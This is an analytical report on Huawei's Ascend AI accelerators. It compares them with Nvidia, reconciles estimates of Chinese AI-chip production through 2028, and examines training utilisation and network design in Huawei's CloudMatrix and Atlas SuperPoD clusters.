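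Huawei is trying the folding method on phone chips before using it on Ascend chips. It says the folded Kirin chip of 2026 has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41 per cent less power and reaches a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. By 2031 Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4 nm process. Epoch AI notes that this may require a third layer, since the target is 400 million transistors per square millimetre and two layers of today's logic can hold about 310 million.

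AI accelerators are harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. An Ascend uses hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-layer stacks would work with phone dies at a 70 per cent yield, but only about 1 per cent with 800 mm² dies. This assumes that the factory cannot remove bad dies before stacking, as when it bonds two whole wafers together. Other machines pick out tested dies and bond them one at a time, which would avoid most of this loss.

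Epoch AI's timetable lists the Ascend 970 and 980 as unfolded and introduces LogicFolding only in 2030, with the 990. Huawei's September announcement might seem to contradict this, because Wang said the "Tau (τ) Scaling Law" would keep the 970 and 980 doubling in speed. Reports of a new "Tao" architecture in these chips probably refer to the same phrase.

The two accounts are compatible. Tau is Huawei's symbol for the time a system spends computing and moving data, and Tau Scaling covers any method of reducing it, including faster memory, larger packages, better networks and improved software. LogicFolding is one such method, but Wang's statement about the 970 and 980 does not mention it. Epoch AI compiled its timetable before the September revision, so Huawei could still introduce LogicFolding earlier than the timetable shows. The 980 needs a lot of silicon, which gives Huawei a reason to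 try.

Even then, folding would add little to the total supply of compute. A folded chip has more logic in the same footprint, but SMIC still has to make both layers, and the number of memory stacks in China stays the same. The main benefit would be faster individual chips, plus any gains from lower power and higher clock speeds.

### The gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Comparing each Ascend with the Nvidia chip of the same speed is one way to check this. The 960DT's 2 PFLOPS in FP8 nearly matches the H100, which began shipping in 2022, more than four years before the 960DT's announced date. The 970's 14 PFLOPS in FP4 slightly exceeds the 13.5 PFLOPS of Nvidia's B300. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* dates the B300 to late 2025, about three years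 before the 970. So the lag is longer for FP8 than for FP4, where Huawei has concentrated its latest improvements.

The ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's newest chips changes more from year to year. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at almost seven times the FP4 speed of Huawei's 950 and expected the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. That matches the ratio between Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which delivers 35 PFLOPS in training, and the 950, which delivers 2. If Huawei's 960DT arrives in early 2027 with 4 PFLOPS, Rubin will be about 9 times as fast. Huawei would still be catching up slowly, since the 980, planned for 2029, would reach 28 PFLOPS, less than Rubin.

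Nvidia's twofold lead in transistor density will also grow. In 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend, Nvidia plans to release Feynman, which will reportedly stack two layers of logic on a 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as an Ascend on N+4. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with Rubin's 22 TB/s about 2.3 times that of the 960DT.

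Huawei does not dispute that its individual chips are weaker. Xu told the 2025 conference that mainland China would lag in chipmaking processes for a relatively long time, and that Huawei would compensate by connecting many more chips into one system, the SuperPoD. He said a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin system. But the SuperPoD has 8,192 accelerators, so by Huawei's own figures each Rubin chip would be about 17 times as fast as a 950DT, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. The SuperPoD also fills 160 cabinets, while the Nvidia system fits in one rack.

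Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argued in a research note quoted by The Straits Times that system design, packaging and better software are narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI considers this possible but finds too little evidence from production workloads to assume that Huawei's systems make up for its chips. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train mostly on Nvidia hardware, according to The Straits Times. Tom's Hardware says systems with so many chips use a lot of power, which makes them less attractive to customers who can buy from Nvidia or AMD.

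The larger difficulty for Chinese training compute is that building systems from many weak chips uses up scarce accelerators. A good network lets a training run achieve a larger share of the chips' rated speed, but it doesn't increase the total rated speed of the chips Huawei has made. One full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would use about 3 per cent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would provide the rated speed of about 4,100 H100s.

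## How many accelerators China can produce each year to 2028

Huawei does not publish production figures, so analysts estimate its output from its dies, memory, orders and shipments. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascend accelerators, and most estimates for 2026 fall between 1 million and 2 million. Few analysts have published a figure for 2027 or 2028.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis based their estimate on the supply of dies and memory. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in* (2025) reported Huawei's internal targets, citing unnamed people. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire (2025) gave a median and a high scenario. IDC, a market research firm, counts shipments, and Reuters reported its figures for the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, 2026). The US Commerce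 Department gave its figure to Congress.

| Source and date | Unit | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | Ascends, production capacity | | 200,000 or fewer | | | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Ascends shipped | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (910Cs with Chinese HBM only) | | |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 910C accelerators, target | | about 300,000 | 600,000 | | |
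| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Ascend dies, target | | up to 1 million | up to 1.6 million | | |
| McGuire, December 2025, median | Huawei accelerators | | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | |
| McGuire, December 2025, high | Huawei accelerators | | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends produced | | 800,000 | 1.5 million | | |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | H100-equivalents, all memory sources | | | 880,000 | | |
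| Epoch AI, 2026 | H100-equivalents, Chinese HBM only | | | about 120,000 | | about 1 million |
| IDC, 2026 | Huawei accelerators shipped, January to June | | more than 300,000 | 572,000 | | |

### Why the estimates for 2025 disagree

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of export controls. At a House hearing on 12 June 2025, a congressman asked him whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's figure of 200,000 chips was the government's formal estimate, and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's (House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). Kessler replied that the figure was for Huawei's Ascends, and put the company's capacity to make them in 2025 "at or below 200,000" (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, 2025). He also warned Congress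 against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025).

The figure of 200,000 is almost certainly too low as a count of everything Huawei shipped. IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025 alone. Huawei's reported revenue also suggests a higher count. The Financial Times reported that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, though Reuters could not verify the report (Arámburo, 2026). That revenue works out to about $9,300 per accelerator if Huawei shipped 805,000, but $37,500 if it shipped 200,000, which is nearly the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300.

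Kessler spoke of production capacity, so he may have counted only what Chinese factories could supply and left out accelerators built from TSMC-made dies. If so, his figure and a much higher count of shipments could both be right. Patel and colleagues rejected Kessler's figure as "significantly off the mark", arguing that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with only a small part of its capacity.

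Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 covers only the 910C. Huawei told customers it could sell 200,000 of them by the end of the year, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud unit and possibly for state-linked projects. Patel and colleagues put 910C shipments at 653,000, more than twice Bloomberg's figure. The gap remains if we count dies instead of accelerators, because 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs contain about 1.46 million dies, and Bloomberg's sources gave a maximum of 1 million.

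The estimates of total Ascend production differ less than the estimates of 910C production. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs would require 600,000 dies, or 750,000 if a fifth of the packages failed. If Huawei put all the remaining dies into 910Bs, it could have made between 500,000 and 700,000 Ascends in total. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei's output had improved considerably over the summer, so a strong second half could have brought the total nearer to 800,000.

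McGuire chose 400,000 for his median case as the high end of the public estimates, and described his high case of 800,000 as double the highest estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire credits the firm with a forecast of up to 1.5 million dies and 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis's September report instead expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1.5 million accelerators, and Chinese-made HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. McGuire may have used another SemiAnalysis report or mixed up the years. Either way, his high case is a better guide to 2025 than his median case.

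Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 adds little independent support for SemiAnalysis's 805,000 because, according to Epoch AI's methodology for its chip sales data, it combines other analysts' estimates of Huawei's volumes. IDC's count is a more useful check because it measures shipments. IDC counted 300,000 in six months, which is compatible with anything from 600,000 to 800,000 for the year.

### The 2026 estimate by chip and memory source

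Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 counts dies, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip that Bloomberg's sources described as having four. That comes to 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 accelerators. The target also included dies Huawei already had in stock, so not all of it was new production.

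The plan didn't include the 950PR, for which Huawei later set a target of about 750,000. Adding those brings the total to 1.45 million accelerators, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's median for 2026 breaks down as follows, with H100-equivalents based on the chips' announced speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Low-cost memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | Reported production target |
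| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 350,000 | Stockpile minus estimated use |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | Model of wafers and yields |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | Two distributors' revenue |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 890,000 | |

The total differs slightly from Epoch AI's 880,000 because of rounding. If every 950 Huawei sold were the 919-TFLOPS, 32-core version, the total would be about 840,000.

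The count for half of the accelerators in the table is based on a company target. Epoch AI's estimate agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but that figure is also a company expectation, so the two may agree only because both reflect Huawei's plans.

Foreign memory goes into 510,000 of the accelerators, which provide about 390,000 H100-equivalents, or 44 per cent of the total computing power. Without it, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them in 950PRs, whose slow memory suits inference better than training. Only the 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM are both suited to training and independent of foreign memory, and they provide 14 per cent of the total computing power. CXMT had shown little public sign of making HBM in volume by late 2026. If none of these 950DTs arrived that year, the total would fall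 to 1.26 million accelerators and about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

According to IDC, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. To reach the estimated 1.5 million for the year, it would need to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62 per cent more than in the first. That is plausible, because Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half. Shipments also rose in the second half of 2025, if Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 accelerators by June and about 800,000 in the full year. The same proportional increase in 2026 would give about 1.5 million. If Huawei shipped no more in the second half than in the first, the total would be 1.14 million.

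The first-half figure has already passed the forecast by Patel and colleagues, who wrote that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for at most 300,000. Their estimate of Chinese HBM may still prove right or even too high, but they expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025. They also dismissed slower memory as an alternative to HBM, but Huawei then made a low-bandwidth chip its main product and Chinese companies bought it.

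Huawei's expected revenue gives less support to the figure of 1.5 million accelerators. According to Arámburo, Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders it had received by May. That is $8,000 each for 1.5 million accelerators. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. The 950DT may be cheaper than Epoch AI assumes, and later orders and price increases will have raised the revenue. Huawei may also use many chips in its own cloud without selling them. If these factors don't explain the low revenue per chip, the revenue figure would suggest that Huawei makes fewer than 1.5 million.

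Huawei has also said that it has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, which are systems of linked Ascend accelerators, to over 370 customers (The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). If each had 384 accelerators, like Huawei's 2025 system, they would contain more than 384,000 in total, well within the number Huawei is thought to have made. But Huawei did not disclose their sizes, and many may be smaller.

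### Comparison with Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will produce 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei's 1.5 million is a quarter of the 2026 figure, but the average Nvidia chip counts as about 3.9 H100-equivalents and the average Ascend as about 0.6. Huawei's total is therefore 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favour Huawei raises this to 6 per cent.

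Other analysts put the share lower. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The institute expects the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s. One B300 is about 3.4 H100-equivalents, if its FP8 speed is half its FP4 speed of 13.5 PFLOPS. On that assumption, US production is 23.5 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia, and Huawei's is between 230,000 and 470,000.

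The two estimates agree on American output but differ by a factor of two or more on Huawei's. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 500,000, near the top of the institute's range. The number of 950PRs, and whether to count them at their full rated speed, is therefore one of the largest sources of disagreement about 2026.

Market figures also suggest that China's share is low. Chinese companies supplied about 6 per cent of the global AI chip market by value in the first half of 2026 and American companies about 94 per cent, according to a Dadao Times Think Tank report relayed by Global Times. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. If that ratio held for the whole market, all Chinese makers together would have supplied only about 2 per cent of the computing power.

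### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

For later years, Epoch AI estimates how much computing power Huawei could produce if its only HBM came from CXMT and XMC. In 2026 Huawei could make the 240,000 950DTs in the table, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. By 2028 it could produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia's output is projected to grow to nearly 100 million over the same period, and Huawei's would rise from about half a per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent.

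The growth comes mainly from the HBM wafers that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to add. If the yield stayed at about 25 per cent and a fifth of finished packages failed, the memory reaching Huawei would support the following numbers of accelerators:

| Year | HBM stacks for Huawei | If it makes 96 GB 950DTs | If it makes 288 GB 960DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4 million | 290,000 (150,000 H100-equivalents) | |
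| 2027 | 4.8 million | 950,000 (480,000 H100-equivalents) | 320,000 (320,000 H100-equivalents) |
| 2028 | 8.4 million | | 560,000 (570,000 H100-equivalents) |

For 960DT production to reach nearly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, CXMT would have to raise its overall yield to a little over 40 per cent. That would be a large but not extreme improvement. If CXMT's HBM dies reached the yield of mature DRAM, its overall yield would be about 60 per cent even without better stacking.

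Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. In 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the gap is about 100 times. Nvidia therefore offsets most of the gain from CXMT's expansion by pairing each gigabyte with faster logic.

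Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes with Chinese memory to match the total bandwidth of 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, which is 1.4 per cent and 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's total. Bandwidth is a better guide to how much text the chips can generate than to how much arithmetic they can do in a large training run.

These forecasts are uncertain for both Nvidia and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the Rubin Ultra, the chip Nvidia will mainly sell in 2028, will be one to two times as fast as the ordinary Rubin, and reports of its memory range from 192 GB to 1 TB. Huawei's output depends on CXMT's yields and timing, and on how much memory Huawei puts in each 960. But Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, so better data on any one of these inputs would be unlikely to change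 the basic comparison.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, over three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026.

Logic die supply would also become a problem at that volume. At four dies per Ascend 960 and 50 good dies per wafer, Huawei would need about 73,000 wafers a month before packaging losses, which is nearly all the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2027.

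The Chinese-HBM path also leaves out chips with cheaper memory. The 960PR has the same announced FP8 speed as the 960DT. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs in 2028, matching its 2026 target for the 950PR, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents, provided that making their memory didn't use CXMT wafers needed for HBM. Total output would then be well over 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The figure of 1 million is therefore more useful as an estimate of chips suited to training than as a limit on everything Huawei can make.

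McGuire's scenarios for 2027 are higher. His median case is 2 million 950s, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, and his high case is 4 million, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. He estimates that Huawei would still produce only 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in the median case and 2 per cent in the high case. He projected growth from the 2025 estimates rather than from the supply of wafers and memory, but his figures can be checked against that supply.

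In 2027, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 950,000 of the smaller 950DTs at current yields. McGuire's median is possible if the other million or so are 950PRs, which would be a moderate increase on the target for 2026. In the high case, about 3 million would have to be 950PRs or contain foreign HBM. Making the logic dies for 4 million 950s would take about 17,000 wafers a month, assuming 50 good dies per wafer and an 80 per cent packaging yield. SMIC could process that many if SemiAnalysis is right about its capacity, but this would use almost all of the output that Nikkei's sources attributed to the whole country in early 2026.

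McGuire doesn't give a production figure for 2028, but he estimated that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so his estimate implies that even in his high case, China wouldn't produce roughly 3 million H100-equivalents a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million is about three times Epoch AI's 2028 estimate for production using Chinese HBM, and about 3 per cent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

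### Cambricon, T-Head and the other makers

Huawei accounts for less than half of non-Nvidia accelerator shipments in China. The table shows IDC's shipment shares for the first half of 2026, as Baptista and Pan reported. IDC gave unit figures only for Nvidia and Huawei, so the other unit figures are each company's share multiplied by the total of 2.008 million.

| Supplier | Share of shipments in China | Accelerators, January to June 2026 |
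|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers, and nine of them shipped more than a year earlier. Six of the 11 are in the last row, which probably also includes foreign suppliers such as AMD. Chinese companies therefore shipped at most 1.33 million accelerators in the half-year.

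The figures are slightly inconsistent. IDC says that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95 per cent of the 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators, or about 965,000. Their shares of the whole market add up to at most about 920,000, even after allowing for rounding. The estimates for individual companies could therefore be off by tens of thousands.

Cambricon is the clearest example of the gap between planned and actual output. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cited a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators that year, including up to 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. That would have more than tripled its 2025 output. Its market share, as reported by IDC, implies that it shipped about 100,000 in the first half, so it would need to ship about 400,000 in the second. It seems able to double its 2025 output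 but not to reach the target.

According to the same report, low yields limit Cambricon's production. SMIC makes the Siyuan 590 and 690 on its N+2 process, and only about 20 per cent of Cambricon's largest dies work. That is close to the 18 per cent yield calculated from Epoch AI's defect density for the 665 mm² die in a 910C, so it supports the estimates of SMIC's yields. Cambricon also needs HBM.

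The logic for 300,000 Cambricon accelerators would need only about 2,000 wafers a month if each accelerator used one large die, 20% of dies worked and 20% of packages failed. With four HBM stacks each and the same packaging losses, they would need 1.5 million stacks, nearly all of the 1.7 million that CXMT is estimated to make in 2026. Cambricon could use older foreign memory or fewer stacks per chip, but making 300,000 of these accelerators with Chinese HBM would take most of the supply Huawei needs.

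IDC does not identify the factories that make the other companies' chips. McGuire notes that US controls bar T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon from foreign foundries, so they have to rely on Chinese ones for new production, mainly SMIC at 7 nm. Some accelerators shipped in 2026 may still contain dies that foreign foundries made before US rules tightened in late 2024, and simpler chips can use older processes. But these companies cannot increase shipments much by using old dies.

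Smaller firms are growing from a low base. Global Times reported third-quarter 2026 revenue of 1.5 billion yuan (about $225 million) for MetaX and 1.55 billion yuan for Moore Threads. At $9,300 per accelerator, the average implied by Huawei's 2025 revenue, each would have sold roughly 25,000 in the quarter. Moore Threads also sells other graphics products, so it probably sold fewer.

Adding up every company's target would overstate China's total, because a CXMT stack used in a Cambricon chip is not available for Huawei's 950DT, and a SMIC wafer used for Cambricon's Siyuan dies is not available for Ascend dies. Epoch AI's model accounts for this by allocating 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM to Huawei in 2026. The remaining quarter, about 430,000 stacks, would be enough for only about 85,000 accelerators with four stacks each. Huawei's rivals must therefore use foreign memory, cheaper memory or both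 in most of the chips they ship.

Huawei's Chinese rivals add less computing power than their shipments suggest. When dividing up memory supplies, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei has 80 per cent of Chinese AI compute. On that basis, total Chinese production would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Doubling the 760,000 accelerators that the other suppliers shipped in the first half, and counting each as fast as a 950, gives a generous upper estimate of about 1.6 million for the whole country, or 7 per cent of Nvidia's output. Many of the other suppliers' chips are slower than a 950, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower estimate.

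### IDC's 2 million and TrendForce's 5 million

The market research firm TrendForce expects China's shipments of high-end AI chips to rise 83 per cent to 5 million in 2026, according to Chinese media cited by Global Times in November. IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators in the first half of the year. If both firms count the same kinds of chips, about 3 million would have to ship in the second half to meet TrendForce's forecast, about 50 per cent more than in the first.

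IDC and TrendForce may nearly agree about the size of the accelerator market in 2026, though they disagree widely about 2025. TrendForce's figures imply about 2.7 million chips in 2025, and its forecast of 83 per cent growth would bring that to about 4.9 million in 2026. IDC's growth rates for the separate parts of the market imply that about 1.9 million accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025 alone, so its total for that year was probably close to 4 million. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19 per cent in 2026, which would bring them to about 4.5 to 5 million.

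TrendForce may instead be counting only Chinese-designed chips. Shipments by companies other than Nvidia rose about 90 per cent, from about 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 1.33 million in the first half of 2026, which is close to TrendForce's growth rate. On that count, though, Chinese companies would have to ship nearly 3.7 million chips in the second half of 2026, almost three times as many as in the first. Counting dies instead of packages would raise the number, since each of Huawei's current chips contains two, but nothing in the report suggests that TrendForce did so.

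None of these interpretations fits both the level and the growth rate. The 5 million figure is most useful as a rough upper limit on all accelerators reaching Chinese customers, including Nvidia's. It would be far too high as an estimate of what Chinese factories produce. IDC's figures imply about 2.7 million accelerators from suppliers other than Nvidia if the second half of the year matched the first, and perhaps 3.5 million if those suppliers grew as fast as Epoch AI expects Huawei to.

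Sources disagree about Nvidia's share of the Chinese accelerator market. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it at zero, while IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months. Huang may have meant current direct sales. IDC did not say which models it counted, or whether it included chips such as the B200 and B300, which reach China only through smuggling.

### Signs of shortage

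Customers want more accelerators than Chinese makers can supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted this at its September conference, having already given up large-scale sales abroad to serve customers at home. In the spring, Tom's Hardware reported that the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20 per cent and that the target of 750,000 units would fall short of demand. Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent.

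These signs do not show how many chips Huawei makes, because a company can sell out at 1 million accelerators or at 2 million. Prices can also rise because of higher costs, and memory became much more expensive in 2026. Demand comes partly from policy, since Beijing requires companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

IDC's shipment figures are more useful in a sold-out market, because customers take every chip a maker can finish and shipments stay close to production. Huawei's 572,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 are therefore probably a good measure of its production, apart from chips it kept for itself and a delay of some weeks between the factory and the customer.

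Buyers are short of chips even though Chinese chipmakers have roughly doubled their shipments, because Nvidia's shipments to China have fallen. According to IDC, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while other suppliers' rose by about 640,000. Total shipments grew by only about 5 per cent in a year when Chinese companies were rapidly expanding their use of AI.

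## Training large models on Ascend clusters

Estimates of Huawei's output use the chips' rated speed, but a training run reaches only part of it because chips wait for data from one another, some fail, and software rarely keeps every arithmetic unit busy. In published measurements of Ascend runs, developers report 19 to 48 per cent of rated speed, with large models towards the lower end.

### Where the speed goes

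A large model does not fit into one accelerator's memory, so developers divide it among many. Some chips hold different layers, others share the arithmetic of a single layer, and groups of chips train identical copies of the model on different text. After every step the copies have to combine their results before any can continue, so one slow chip can delay thousands of others.

The largest models are mostly mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Each layer contains hundreds of small neural networks called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) goes to only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic, but the experts that a token needs may be on other chips, so tokens cross the network between chips in every layer.

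Utilisation compares the arithmetic that the model needs with what the chips could have done in the same time:

utilisation = operations per token × tokens per second ÷ (chips × rated speed)

*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei and Zhejiang University, measures how 384 Ascend 910Cs spent their time while training a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters. The chips spent 65.1 per cent of each step computing, 31.4 per cent waiting for communication and 3.5 per cent idle. Sending tokens to their experts took 19.5 per cent of the step, more than any other kind of communication.

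Utilisation was only 19.1 per cent, less than a third of the share of time the chips spent computing. Part of the difference is repeated work. To save memory, the run discarded intermediate results in 47 of the 51 layers and recalculated them later, which added about 30 per cent to the arithmetic but does not count towards utilisation. Even with that work included, the chips ran at only about 38 per cent of rated speed while computing, because many operations in an MoE model are too small to fill the arithmetic units or spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

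Hardware faults also reduce the time a cluster spends training. Suppose that each chip, with its share of cables and switches, runs for 50,000 hours between faults (an invented figure). A cluster of 8,192 chips would then stop about every six hours. If the run saves its progress every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart, each fault wastes about 45 minutes on average, or an eighth of the total time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent utilisation during steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, but an average of 18 per cent because of slow warm-ups after restarts. A 910C cluster needs nearly three times as many chips as a B300 cluster to reach the same 16-bit speed, so with equally reliable parts it would stop nearly three times as often.

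### From the CloudMatrix 384 to the Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Chip designers use a fast network to join a limited number of chips and a slower one to join these groups into a cluster. In Nvidia's current systems, the fast network covers the 72 chips in one rack. Each chip can send 900 GB/s to others in the rack but only 100 GB/s outside it. Huawei's fast network joins many more chips, so that more of a model's traffic can stay on it.

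Huawei's 2025 system, the CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. According to Epoch AI, its network is non-blocking, so all 384 chips can send at their full 400 GB/s at once. Traffic to other CloudMatrix systems goes over an ordinary data-centre network, which has roughly a tenth of the bandwidth, according to Sun and colleagues.

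Huawei builds the Atlas 950 SuperPoD from 950DT chips in three levels. Each rack connects 64 chips, each pod connects 16 racks (1,024 chips), and another layer of switches connects eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips. Data sent to a chip in the same rack takes a short, direct path, while data sent to another pod passes through several shared links, where it competes with other traffic.

| System | Chips on the fast network | Rated speed | Bandwidth per chip, one way |
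|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | – | 0.9 TB/s, guaranteed |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.3 EFLOPS in FP16 | 0.4 TB/s, guaranteed |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | 1.0 TB/s, maximum |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD, 2025 design | 15,488 | about 31 EFLOPS in FP8 | 1.1 TB/s, maximum |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD, 2026 design | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | – |

For the largest training runs, Huawei plans to join SuperPoDs into SuperClusters over a slower network. The Atlas 950 version would contain 64 SuperPoDs, or about 524,000 Ascend 950DT chips. At the production rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would need more than a year and a half to make that many 950DTs.

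### Bandwidth sent and bandwidth guaranteed

The bandwidth figures for the CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 950 measure different things. Each chip in the older CloudMatrix 384 can always send 400 GB/s to any other chip. The 1 TB/s figure for the newer Atlas 950 is the most a chip can send into the network, and a distant chip may receive less if the links between them are busy.

Suppose the links leaving each pod of 1,024 chips can carry only a quarter of what its chips can send (Huawei has not published the real ratio). If every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get 250 GB/s, less than a chip in the CloudMatrix 384 gets.

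The usual measure of this limit is bisection bandwidth, the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of the chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither the bisection bandwidth of its SuperPoDs nor the bandwidth between individual pairs of chips. Huawei does advertise 16 PB/s for the whole Atlas 950 SuperPoD, but that figure is just 8,192 chips multiplied by each chip's combined send and receive bandwidth of 2 TB/s, and it does not measure bandwidth between pods.

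A hierarchical network can still work well if the software keeps the heaviest traffic local. Sun and colleagues put the chips that split one copy of the model on the same fast network, and use the slower network only to combine results across copies.

MoE models may also suit a large SuperPoD. A developer can spread the experts over more chips, so that each chip holds fewer. Huawei says 96 per cent of the messages between experts are two bytes long, so speed depends more on how quickly a chip can start and finish messages than on how much data a link can carry. Epoch AI considers this a plausible advantage, but only if Huawei's software can handle the extra communication.

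Because of its size, a SuperPoD also has more switches, ports and optical modules that can fail. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip racks, and Huawei's system has more than 100 times as many chips.

### The 2026 revision of the Atlas 960

In September 2026 Huawei presented the Atlas 960E, which has about a quarter as many chips as the 960 SuperPoD it had planned a year earlier. Each chip is twice as fast as a 950, so the Atlas 960E matches the 8 EFLOPS of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with half as many chips. Huawei has not explained what happened to the larger design.

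Huawei says the Atlas 960E also uses far fewer optical parts, with 5,500 optical engines of 7.2 Tbit/s placed close to the processors instead of 48,000 separate modules of 800 Gbit/s. The total capacity is almost the same, about 40,000 Tbit/s against 38,000. Having roughly a ninth as many parts should mean fewer failures, if each engine is as reliable as a module.

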